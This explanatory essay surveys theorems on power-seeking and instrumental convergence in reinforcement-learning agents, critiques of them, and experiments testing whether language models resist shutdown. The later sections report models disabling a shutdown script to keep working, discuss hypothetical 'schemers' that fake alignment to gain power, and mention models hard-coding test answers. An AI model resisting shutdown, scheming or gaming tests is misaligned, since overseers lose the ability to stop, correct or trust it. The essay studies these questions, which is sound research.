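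$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value, the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can get starting from $s$. We subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The first reward it can influence comes one step later and is discounted by $\gamma$, so we divide by $\gamma$ to undo this. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the total into an average per step. Without this factor, the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

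We can check the formula on an agent stuck forever in a state with reward 0.6. The optimal value is $0.6/(1-\gamma)$, and subtracting the initial 0.6 leaves $0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives 0.6, which is the reward the agent gets at every step.

### Candy, chocolate and a hug

Suppose an agent can choose between eating candy, eating chocolate and hugging a friend, and whatever it chooses goes on forever. The reward for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An optimal agent picks the option with the highest reward. The highest of $n$ such numbers is $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the agent's POWER is 3/4. If candy were the only option, its POWER would be 1/2. That is the minimum for these rewards, so even a permanently switched-off agent has a POWER of 1/2.

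Now suppose the agent can have candy immediately, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. After waiting, it has two outcomes to choose from, so its POWER is 2/3, compared with 1/2 after taking the candy. An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Waiting therefore seeks POWER compared with taking the candy at every discount rate.

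Whether waiting is optimal depends on the rewards. Write $c$ for the reward of candy, $w$ for the reward of the waiting state, and $m$ for the larger of the chocolate and hug rewards. Averaged per step, candy gives $c$ and waiting gives $(1-\gamma)w + \gamma m$. Since $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below some number in that range is just the number itself. The chance that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of $(1-\gamma)w + \gamma m$:

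$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{2\gamma}{3} = \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next step matters to the agent, and waiting is optimal half the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting is optimal 65% of the time. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the share approaches 2/3, because almost all that matters is the final outcome, and two of the three possible outcomes require waiting.

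Having to wait also reduces POWER. In the early version, Turner compares a state where an agent can immediately choose between two final outcomes with one where it can choose among three after a forced step. The second state has more POWER only if $\gamma$ is above 2/3.

### What "most reward functions" means

The 2/3 figure depends on rewards being independent and having the same distribution in every state, which the early version assumed throughout. But nobody sets an AI system's goals by drawing random numbers, and if candy is the only thing with any reward, an optimal agent takes the candy. The published version drops the independence assumption and covers any distribution over reward functions, including one that always gives the same reward function, but its results are about what happens when we rearrange the rewards.

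Take an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. Suppose candy has a reward of 1, chocolate 0.5 and a hug 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three outcomes. Candy gets the 1 in two of them, so taking candy is optimal in two cases and waiting in the other four. If candy has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are only three distinct arrangements, and waiting is optimal in two. (The full definition also rearranges the rewards of the starting and waiting states, but at $\gamma = 1$ that doesn't change the proportions.)

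A rearrangement like this is called a permutation. Turner and his co-authors say that waiting is better than candy for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make waiting strictly better as make candy strictly better. The same definition works for a distribution over reward functions if we permute the states in the whole distribution and compare probabilities.

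The result holds for every starting reward function, so no choice of numbers can get around it. But an exact tie counts as "most", and the result doesn't establish whether waiting is optimal for the reward function we started with. If a developer rewards candy, for example, the agent takes candy. The definition also counts every permutation equally. Turner and his co-authors note in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others, and whether the count has any bearing on probabilities is disputed.

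### The two main results

Suppose a robot faces two doors. The left door leads to a hall whose only exit goes to a garden. The right door leads to a hall with two exits, one to a beach and one to a forest. The robot can't turn back, and it stays forever in the last place it reaches.

Each way of acting gives a list of how often the robot visits each state, with later visits counting for less. The list for going to the garden has 1 for the fork, $\gamma$ for the left hall and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ for the garden. The value of going to the garden is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. The "options" in the theorems are lists of this kind, and the optimal value is the largest such sum among the available options.

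If we swap the two halls and swap the garden with the beach, the option of going left to the garden becomes the option of going right to the beach. In this sense, the options behind the right door include a copy of those behind the left door, plus the forest. Both main results depend on finding such a swap, in which each state either trades places with one other state or stays where it is.

- **States with more options have more POWER.** Suppose a swap turns every option at one state into an option at another, ignoring options that aren't strictly best for any reward function. Then for most reward distributions, the other state has at least as much POWER, at every discount rate.
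- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose a swap turns every option that follows one action into an option that follows another. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states beyond those two actions only by taking one of them now. Then for most reward functions the action with the larger set is optimal at least as often, at every discount rate. It also seeks POWER if the agent can't return to its current state after taking the other action.

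The proof is short. Suppose that for some reward function $R$, the left door is strictly better. Let $\phi R$ be the reward function after the swap, and let $V(\text{left})$ and $V(\text{right})$ be the most the robot can get by going through each door. Then

$$V_{\phi R}(\text{right}) \ge V_R(\text{left}) > V_R(\text{right}) \ge V_{\phi R}(\text{left}).$$

The first inequality holds because, after the swap, the robot can get by going right whatever it could previously get by going left. The last holds because whatever it can now get by going left, it could previously get by going right. So whenever going left is better under $R$, going right is better under $\phi R$. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that makes the left door better is paired with its own permutation that makes the right door better. The left door therefore can't be better for a majority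 of the reward functions.

The forest prevents this from always being a tie. If the forest has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, going right is optimal both before and after the swap. Turner and his co-authors prove in general that if the larger set has an extra option that is strictly best for some reward function, the opposite "most" statement is false.

On AXRP, Turner illustrates this with someone who needs to go shopping and phones a friend, either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life". The insult rules out getting a lift but leaves the caller's other options unchanged. Asking therefore keeps strictly more options open and is optimal for most goals, with exceptions such as only wanting to insult the friend.

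The symmetry has to be exact, and even the candy example lacks it for discount rates below 1. The agent can have candy one step earlier than chocolate, so no swap turns "candy forever" into "wait once, then chocolate forever". Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that the required symmetries are hard to satisfy, and they prove further results for $\gamma = 1$, where rewards along the way no longer matter. An option is then a state where the agent can stay forever or a loop it can repeat forever. If two actions lead to separate sets of options, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, the action leading to the larger set is optimal at least as often for most reward functions. This covers the candy example, because swapping candy with chocolate is enough.

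Randomness makes the symmetry harder to find. One commenter imagined a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which at least one of the ghosts that hunt the player always moves at random. If each final screen records where the ghosts are, no policy that keeps the player alive is guaranteed to end on a particular screen. Dying immediately always leads to the same screen, so no swap can match it with anything the player could reach by surviving. Turner and his co-authors list irregular randomness among the problems for future work. In the interview, Turner suspected that changing one probability by 0.0001 would only slightly weaken the conclusion, but he hadn't proved this.

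### Shutdown as a state with no exits

The best-known application models shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Suppose there are ten other states that the agent can reach and stay in forever. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward lets itself be switched off only if shutdown has, or ties for, the highest reward of the eleven. If all the rewards are different, shutdown has the highest in one out of every eleven ways of assigning them to the states. With a hundred other states, the fraction is one in 101.

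More generally, Turner and his co-authors prove that for any single state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, as long as there is somewhere else to stay. They note that a robot that could idle in the middle of a room will usually not settle there, but may well pass through on its way to somewhere else. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so the agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

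"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies this to Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, moving right is optimal for most reward functions. For any reward function that makes it best to die now, swapping the rewards of this "game over" state and one from a later level gives a reward function that makes it best to survive, because the agent can reach the later state only by surviving.

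But the agent is dead in that later state too. An agent that dies on level 53 counts as having kept its options open on level 1, so the theorem shows only that the agent tends to avoid dying now. A robot that does a week's work and then lets someone switch it off is also consistent with the theorem, if the final state includes the state of the world at the end of the week.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the argument depends on such details. It works if the final screen shows the player's score, because there are then many final states. If the screen only ever shows "game over", all games that end do so in the same state, and Turner agreed that optimal policies then need not tend towards survival. Filan said this made agents that care only about long-run average reward a bad model of how smart agents would behave, and Turner agreed. Turner would instead look at agents that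 care a great deal about the future but not quite without limit, though the required symmetry is harder to find for them. So the result depends on how finely we divide up the states, which is our choice rather than a fact about the machine.

### When the powerful choice is not the optimal one

Turner shows that even in very small MDPs, optimal agents don't always head for states with more power. Earlier versions of the argument left the impression that they do.

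In one counterexample, an agent can go to a glade, where it stays forever, or to an oasis. From the oasis it has to continue to a rock, and from there it chooses between a mountain and a house. The rewards are independent, but high rewards are more likely than low ones: the chance that a reward is below $x$ is $x^2$. The average reward is then 2/3. With $\gamma = 0.12$, the agent's POWER is about 0.667 at the glade and 0.683 at the oasis. Going to the glade is optimal when

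$$R(\text{glade}) \ge 0.88\,R(\text{oasis}) + 0.1056\,R(\text{rock}) + 0.0144\,\max\{R(\text{mountain}), R(\text{house})\}.$$

This happens about 50.9% of the time, so the less powerful choice is slightly more likely to be optimal. With so low a $\gamma$, the agent is mostly comparing two rewards that have the same distribution, so the figure of about 91% that also circulates for this example can't be right. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance falls to 49.8%, and the oasis is slightly more likely to be optimal.

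The difference arises because POWER is an average over reward functions, so a few cases with large gains can raise it, while the chance of being optimal depends only on how often one choice beats the other. When low rewards are rare but pull the average down, a single reward is above the average more than half the time. The glade depends on a single reward, while the oasis depends on a mixture of several, which lies closer to the average. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because no swap turns staying in the glade into a route through the oasis.

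Larger gaps appear when the sets of endings overlap. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a junction, with one road to the sea and one to the mountains, or go first to an inn. At the inn they can stay forever or continue to the junction. When $\gamma$ is close to 1 and rewards are independent and uniform, POWER is about 3/4 at the inn and 2/3 at the junction. But anyone who prefers the sea or the mountains does better by going straight to the junction, so going to the inn is optimal for only about a third of reward functions. On AXRP, Turner described someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. They could spend a step upgrading their teleporter to reach that place too, but for most destinations the upgrade would waste time.

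Optimal agents also give up power. The agent that waits has a POWER of 2/3, and it loses some of that when it chooses chocolate. Turner proves that at $\gamma = 1$, if an agent can stay where it is, no other action leads to more POWER than staying. But few optimal policies keep an agent in place just to preserve its options, because an agent gains nothing from options it never uses.

A commenter questioned the paper's main claim with the example of a car on a one-way street with five places. The car can either stay put or move on to the next place, and the last place represents shutdown. At the start of the street, staying put keeps all five endings available. But with independent rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, moving on is optimal for about four fifths of reward functions, because the best of the five places is usually further ahead. The commenter asked which condition of the theorem this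 case violated.

Turner replied that the sets of endings aren't separate, because a car that stays put for now can still reach everything further along. He also pointed out that optimal policies usually end somewhere other than shutdown, and that only about one in five in this example reaches the end. Both sides were right about the example, since most optimal policies give up POWER at the start of the street and most also avoid shutdown. Turner conceded that the paper should explain more clearly when its results apply.

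POWER can also give odd results for agents with limited knowledge, because it assumes the best policy whether or not a real agent could find it. Turner observes that one policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In another of his examples, one state leads to two endings that are easy to find. Another state leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The state with three endings has more POWER, but an agent that knows only the easy actions has more control in the state with two. Turner therefore suggests a variant of POWER that averages over the policies the agent would actually come up with, but the published theorems use the optimal version.

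### What Turner and his co-authors said they had not proved

In the 2019 version, Turner wrote that reasonable interpretations of his theorems contradicted critics who thought worries about AI seeking power project human motives onto machines. In the more cautious published version, Turner and colleagues claim only that certain symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power, and that many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries.

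Turner and his co-authors name several gaps between their theorems and real AI systems. The theorems don't cover partially observable tasks, where the agent can't see the full state, but real tasks are usually like this. Learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they are superhuman. Designers also try to choose good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones, although Turner and his co-authors think it may be hard to find permutations of a reward function that don't reward harmful power-seeking. They don't yet formally understand if, when or why a policy that seeks POWER tends to disempower other agents. They state in the conclusion that the results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

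In the discussion, Turner and his co-authors go further, writing that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In the model, though, avoiding shutdown just means taking one available action instead of another, and nobody tries to prevent it. To conclude that an agent would resist people, we must also assume that it has some way to resist and that resisting leads to endings it couldn't otherwise reach. Turner and his co-authors also conjecture that optimal agents which care a lot about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but no theorem in the paper establishes this.

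The result about states with more POWER is a version of the usefulness claim behind instrumental convergence. The result about optimal actions is closer to the pursuit claim, because it concerns what an optimal agent would do and accounts for rewards the agent gives up along the way. But it applies only to optimal agents and only to choices with the required symmetry. It does answer the objection about human instincts, since the agents in the model have none.

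The title mentions optimal policies but not the required symmetry. A commenter complained that it can suggest the paper proves a core argument for existential risk from AI, and advised people not to cite the paper as if it did. The commenter had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions but found no simple description of the environments the main claim covers, or explanation of why those environments matter. Turner agreed that nobody should cite the paper as such a proof, but thought the warning was out of date because the newer text was more carefully hedged than most work he knew. On relevance, he replied that he could apply the theorems to almost any new environment he thought of, apart from problems he had already flagged, such as partial observability.

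The complaint about the title seems fair. "Optimal policies" is a technical term that many readers will take to mean "very capable AI systems", and "tend to" refers to a count of permutations. Turner said in the AXRP interview that the paper alone shouldn't significantly change anyone's view of the risk from real AI systems, because it concerns optimal policies and agents that can see everything. He later became far more critical of this work.

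## From optimal to trained agents, and Turner's later warnings

A trained AI system follows whatever policy it happened to learn, and Turner and colleagues left such systems to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argued that optimality isn't essential, because the swaps in the proofs also work for many other ways of making decisions.

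### Three endings for Pac-Man

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him immediately, or right, where he ends up with either a cherry or an apple. The three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible cases. As in the candy example, an optimal agent goes left only when dying has the highest utility, so it dies in two of the six cases.

Now we vary the agent's decision rule. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man dies under each of five rules, and each column covers two of the six cases.

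| The agent picks | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best ending | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| the worst ending | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| better endings more often (β = 1) | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| at random among endings worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| at random among all three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

An agent that always picks the worst ending, which Turner and Tadepalli call anti-optimal, dies only when the ghost is worth 0, so it survives in four of the six cases, just like the optimal agent. The noisy chooser in the third row is also more likely to survive than die in four cases. The fourth rule is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. It is more likely to survive than die in two cases, and the other four are ties. (A caption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives two thirds for this rule as well,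 but the figures above it show ties.) The satisficer still fits the pattern because ties count towards "most".

What these rules share is that we can change the outcome by rearranging the utilities. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability. Let $A$ be the endings where Pac-Man dies immediately and $B$ the endings where he doesn't, and let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the chance that the agent picks an ending in $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single rearrangement $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

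$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta) \quad\text{implies}\quad p(B\mid\phi\theta) > p(A\mid\phi\theta).$$

At least as many rearrangements of any $\theta$ then favour survival as favour death, by the same pairing as with the two doors. The parameter is often a utility function, but it doesn't have to be. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that goes to the ghost whatever its parameter isn't retargetable.

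The tendency is stronger if several different swaps work. When the ghost has the highest utility, we can swap its utility with the cherry's or the apple's. This gives two different utility functions that favour survival for each one that favours death. In general, if $n$ swaps work and never lead to the same setting, at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. The 2021 paper had conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved this, provided the larger set contains 500 copies of the smaller one.

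The result is impressively broad, but it leaves "power-seeking" meaning rather little. An agent that picks an ending at random survives two thirds of the time, though it doesn't want anything. An anti-optimal agent survives because most endings aren't the worst one. In both cases the theorem describes what happens across many settings of the procedure, whether or not the agent values staying alive.

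The rules do all assume that the agent is competent enough to bring about the ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that pressed buttons at random might well run into the ghost, even though most endings require it to survive.

### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

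At the start of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose an agent assigns a reward to each action and takes the one with the highest reward. We can swap the reward for going down with the reward for any of the other four actions, so under most assignments of rewards the agent does something other than go down.

Now suppose that every action except going down the ladder is fatal. An agent whose reward depends on its first action will usually die, because four of the five actions kill it. An agent whose reward depends on the final outcome will usually go down, because it can reach many more outcomes that way. Both agents are retargetable, but the theorem predicts opposite behavior for them. It supports self-preservation only if the agent's parameter concerns outcomes and the agent can find how to reach them.

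Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training algorithms will produce agents of this kind. Suppose the training reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, such as keys and swords. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards are. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can also find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, we can swap the two rewards and it will leave. (The swap matters only for a learner that settles for the key. A perfect learner would leave under either set of rewards to collect both items, since every item is worth something.) More recent algorithms can explore the whole level, so they have even more outcomes to aim for.

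From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that once reinforcement learning is good enough, most reward functions will train agents that seek power in the real world. They say their results don't prove that people will build such agents, and list cases where the results aren't worrying or don't apply, such as an AI with goals that match human interests. They also couldn't yet apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

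The speculation also depends on which rewards developers would use. In practice, developers reward things they can observe, such as points, items or finished tasks, and many rearrangements of the outcomes don't correspond to any such reward. The stronger version of the theorem allows for this by requiring every swapped setting to stay within the permitted ones, but someone has to check that it does. Turner and Tadepalli checked this for a few items in one game, and the arguments for that game take several pages.

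### Goals that fit the training

Even if an algorithm is retargetable, training is supposed to give the system a good goal. Krakovna and Kramar (*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, 2023) therefore ask which goals a system could have after training goes well.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had required the same behaviour throughout training, so an agent with either goal would have earned the same reward. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and that each is equally likely.

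The trained agent then finds itself in a new situation. It can shut down, which gives it the reward of the shutdown state once and ends everything, or it can carry on. If it carries on, it can reach at least one recurrent state, meaning a state that it can keep returning to forever. The number of visits it can make, with later ones counting for less, is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right],$$

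where $\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})$ is 1 if the agent is in the recurrent state at time $t$ and 0 if it isn't. If the agent can get there in one step and stay, $V$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 8 and the recurrent state a reward of 0.5. Ignoring the first step's discount, which is the same for both, shutting down is worth 8 and carrying on is worth $10 \times 0.5 = 5$, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.5 and carrying on is worth 80, so the agent carries on. The swap changes the agent's choice in this way whenever $V$ is above 1. If shutting down was optimal, its reward must have been larger than the recurrent state's, and after the swap the agent can collect that larger reward more than once.

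The agent never visited either state in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original. With $n$ suitable recurrent states, there are $n$ such swaps for every goal that favours shutdown, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. The more the agent cares about the future, the more states qualify. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away, but when $\gamma = 0.5$ it must be one step away.

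One of Krakovna and Kramar's stated assumptions is that rewards are never negative. This matters a lot because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. Subtracting 10 from every reward in the example makes shutting down worth −2 and carrying on worth −95. After the swap they are worth −9.5 and −20, so the agent shuts down either way. In the earlier theorems, the agent kept receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, so subtracting the same amount from every reward would not have changed the agent's choice.

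The proof also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. It seems to need the reverse too, an unlisted assumption that the agent can't reach the new situation from any of those states. If a training level had a door to the new area and the agent left it shut, a goal with an enormous reward behind the door wouldn't fit what the agent did. CoinRun avoids this problem because its levels are separate.

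### What training implies about new situations

Thorstad objects to the assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he imagines coming across someone's unattended albino pet snake. You have never been in this situation, but you know not to steal the snake because you have learned what stealing is. Thorstad points out that on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave the albino snake alone than to steal it. Adding options, such as using the snake to scare children, would make leaving it alone even less likely.

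There is good evidence that neural networks don't learn in this way. Researchers trained one on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits, out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 problems gives wrong answers to nearly all the others. If the network were equally likely to learn any of these functions, it would have no real chance of learning to add. But it did well on problems it hadn't seen, which shows that training had favoured a simple rule over an enormous number of arbitrary ones.

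We can see what this does to the theorem by changing the assumption slightly. Suppose the agent is $w$ times as likely to learn a goal that favours shutdown as it is to learn any one of that goal's $n$ swapped versions. The guaranteed chance of avoiding shutdown then falls from $n/(n+1)$ to

$$\frac{n}{n+w}.$$

With nine recurrent states and $w = 81$, it is only 10%. The model specifies $n$ but not $w$, and $n$ depends on how we divide up the states, as with Pac-Man's final screens. Splitting each recurrent state into ten would make $n$ ten times larger.

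Thorstad is therefore right that the theorem gives little reason to expect trained agents to avoid shutdown. But networks that learn simple rules don't necessarily learn the intended ones. The CoinRun agent's rule was simple, which was to run to the end of the level. With shutdown, "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone tells you to stop" are both simple goals, and they could be hard to tell apart because they call for the same behaviour in every training session where nobody asks the agent to stop. A developer can separate them only by including requests to stop in training, which Thorstad agrees would be a good idea. He adds, correctly, that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem isn't an argument for this, because it counts unseen states regardless of which requests were missing from training.

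In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also argues that goals go wrong less often as training becomes broader. A simple agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do the same, it explained why that would be a mistake. This is evidence that the model understands the task, but it shows less clearly how the model would act. As Zhou and Ackerman found with essays, a model's stated preferences may not predict how hard it works to satisfy them.

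### Turner's three warnings

Turner gave the first of his warnings in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He pointed out that when an agent gets a reward, the common reinforcement learning algorithms adjust its network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. In his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Researchers often describe reinforcement learning instead as building an agent that tries to maximize reward.

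Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens that processing. The robot may come to care about clearing rubbish, but it has no particular reason to care about the button. Turner concluded that the reward function does not describe what the trained agent wants.

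This undermines the usual reading of the 2021 theorems, which treat the reward function as the agent's goal. It weakens the later results much less. Krakovna and Kramar cite Turner's essay and distinguish the training reward from the goal the agent learns, although they still assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli treat the reward as an input to the training algorithm, and their theorem is about the policy the algorithm produces. The theorem applies if changing the reward changes the policy in the way the theorem requires, however training produces that change.

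Turner still uses instrumental convergence in the essay to explain why a clever robot would not press the button. Pressing it would train the robot to want button presses, and the robot would then stop clearing rubbish. A robot that wants to clear rubbish has as much reason to avoid being switched off as one that wants reward.

Turner gave the second warning in a note dated 16 May 2023, which he added to an online post about the optimal-policy theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that reward functions aren't goals and that real policies aren't optimal. He also described the work on retargetability as a move away from optimal policies and towards a more realistic treatment of reward, so his warning at that point covered the 2021 theorems and not the 2022 ones.

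By March 2024 he had stopped making that exception. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) criticizes the claim that training will probably produce "schemers", which are AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power. One argument for this claim is that schemers can do well in training with many different goals, while honest systems need fairly specific ones. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training should usually find one. Turner replies that the same reasoning, applied to the addition example, would lead us to expect networks that can't add. In a footnote, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both of his power-seeking papers.

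The retargetability theorem still holds as mathematics, since nobody has found a mistake in the proof. As a prediction about trained systems, it has the same problem as Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. The fact that most settings favour survival tells us what to expect only if we have reason to think the settings are about equally likely, or at least that those favouring shutdown aren't much more likely than the rest. The theorem might still be useful for thinking about developers' mistakes. If a developer can steer a system towards almost any outcome, a harmless goal may have many close variants that are harmful. But we would also need to know which mistakes developers tend to make, and the theorem doesn't address that.

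### Replies about heavier training

Turner's 2024 essay is about language models trained mostly to predict text and then lightly trained on human feedback. He said he wasn't discussing systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about powerful models trained for an extremely long time to achieve outcomes in varied environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because a developer who trains for agency might well get it. But he didn't think it was obvious that disaster would follow.

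This concession is important, and it does not rely on a counting argument. If training rewards a system for reaching outcomes in many different situations, the system may learn to pursue outcomes because that works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) develops a version of this argument. A system with its own broad goals might behave well in training because it expects people to penalize it otherwise. That behaviour would earn high reward, which would strengthen the goals behind it. The system could seek power more directly once it noticed that training was over. This would explain why training might favour such goals, which the counting arguments do not, but it assumes that the system already has those goals and understands its situation.

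Other critics defend the older view of reward. The writer gwern argued with Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and their exchange prompted the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. One example was AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching through possible moves and evaluating the resulting positions with a neural network. With enough search, it reaches the end of the game, where the true result replaces the network's estimates and corrects their errors. Turner replied that in practice much of AlphaZero's skill comes from the network, which might value things that were merely correlated with winning. A further objection is that even a simple training algorithm could produce a network that has learned to seek reward.

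Turner has since moved partly towards his critics. He had argued that an agent wouldn't start out thinking about reward, so training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks a system is more likely to come to seek reward for its own sake than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this unless something specifically encourages it.

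Seeking reward is also very different from finding a shortcut. A model that passes a program's tests by writing in the expected answers, without solving the problem, is exploiting a badly specified task and needn't care about the reward signal. But such behaviour suggests that training can make a model persistent in pursuing a result, and persistence is enough to give it a reason to avoid interruption.

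### Models that expect to be shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad describes, ran the most direct experiments on this. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by disabling the script.

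ScienceAlert reported that 8 of the 13 models interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instructions about how to respond. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad describes as the three most capable, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless explicitly told to avoid it.

Asking the models to allow shutdown usually reduced their resistance. When the request was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if it hadn't finished lowered Grok 4's resistance to 67%, and telling the model that this instruction took priority over all others lowered it to 2%. Most of the tested models resisted more when the request was in the system prompt, even though the standing instructions there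 are meant to carry more authority than the user's message. In one condition, according to Live Science, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) looked at an earlier version of the same experiment. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter test, under which the model had to run the command immediately after the warning. Anything else counted as a failure, including looking around first or trying to submit its answers early. The model complied as follows:

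| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 attempts each. When Gemini didn't comply despite being told it must, its written reasoning was always about finishing the task or saving its work. That reasoning often included the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle, so Gemini may have treated the situation as having no real stakes. Google DeepMind also tried Schlatter and colleagues' clearer instructions, which worked less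 well than its own. This suggests that small differences in wording have a large effect. The researchers don't claim that their instructions would work in every setting.

These experiments don't test the theorems about permutations. Testing them would require training many systems with different rewards and counting how many avoided shutdown. In these experiments, researchers gave already trained models one particular goal that shutdown would interrupt, and some of the models protected that goal. The usefulness claim applies to that case without any theorem.

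The last row of the table is more relevant to Krakovna and Kramar. An agent with a goal drawn at random from all the goals compatible with its training should usually avoid shutdown whether or not it has finished its maths, but none of the three models did. This fits Thorstad's view that training also shapes behaviour in new situations, although nobody outside the companies knows how many similar requests the models had seen in training.

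The change from 7% to 100% also illustrates retargetability fairly well, with the prompt as the parameter. A few sentences switched the model from one outcome to the other. Under the theorem, this flexibility is a source of risk because there are many ways to point a flexible system at outcomes that require it to stay on. But the researchers chose their sentences deliberately, and the same flexibility let them point the model towards shutdown.

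Schlatter and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the resistance is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put completing tasks first. That would support the critics who expect heavier training to produce systems that pursue outcomes. But the study didn't compare versions of the same model that had different amounts of this training, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

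In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that "ambiguous instructions" was the wrong lesson. The critic said the models had worked out that being shut down would stop them from finishing, and had acted on this until an explicit instruction outweighed it. The critic called this instrumental convergence and added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful thing that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that a model might have a narrow tendency to protect its current task or a general habit of preserving itself, learned in training. He thought the narrow tendency explained all the results. The critic saw no real difference, since a model that thought harder would find that staying on helps with more and more tasks. However, if a model has nothing left to do, only the general habit would lead it to resist shutdown. In 2,000 attempts with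 the maths already finished, no model resisted.

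## Instrumental convergence tested with decision theory

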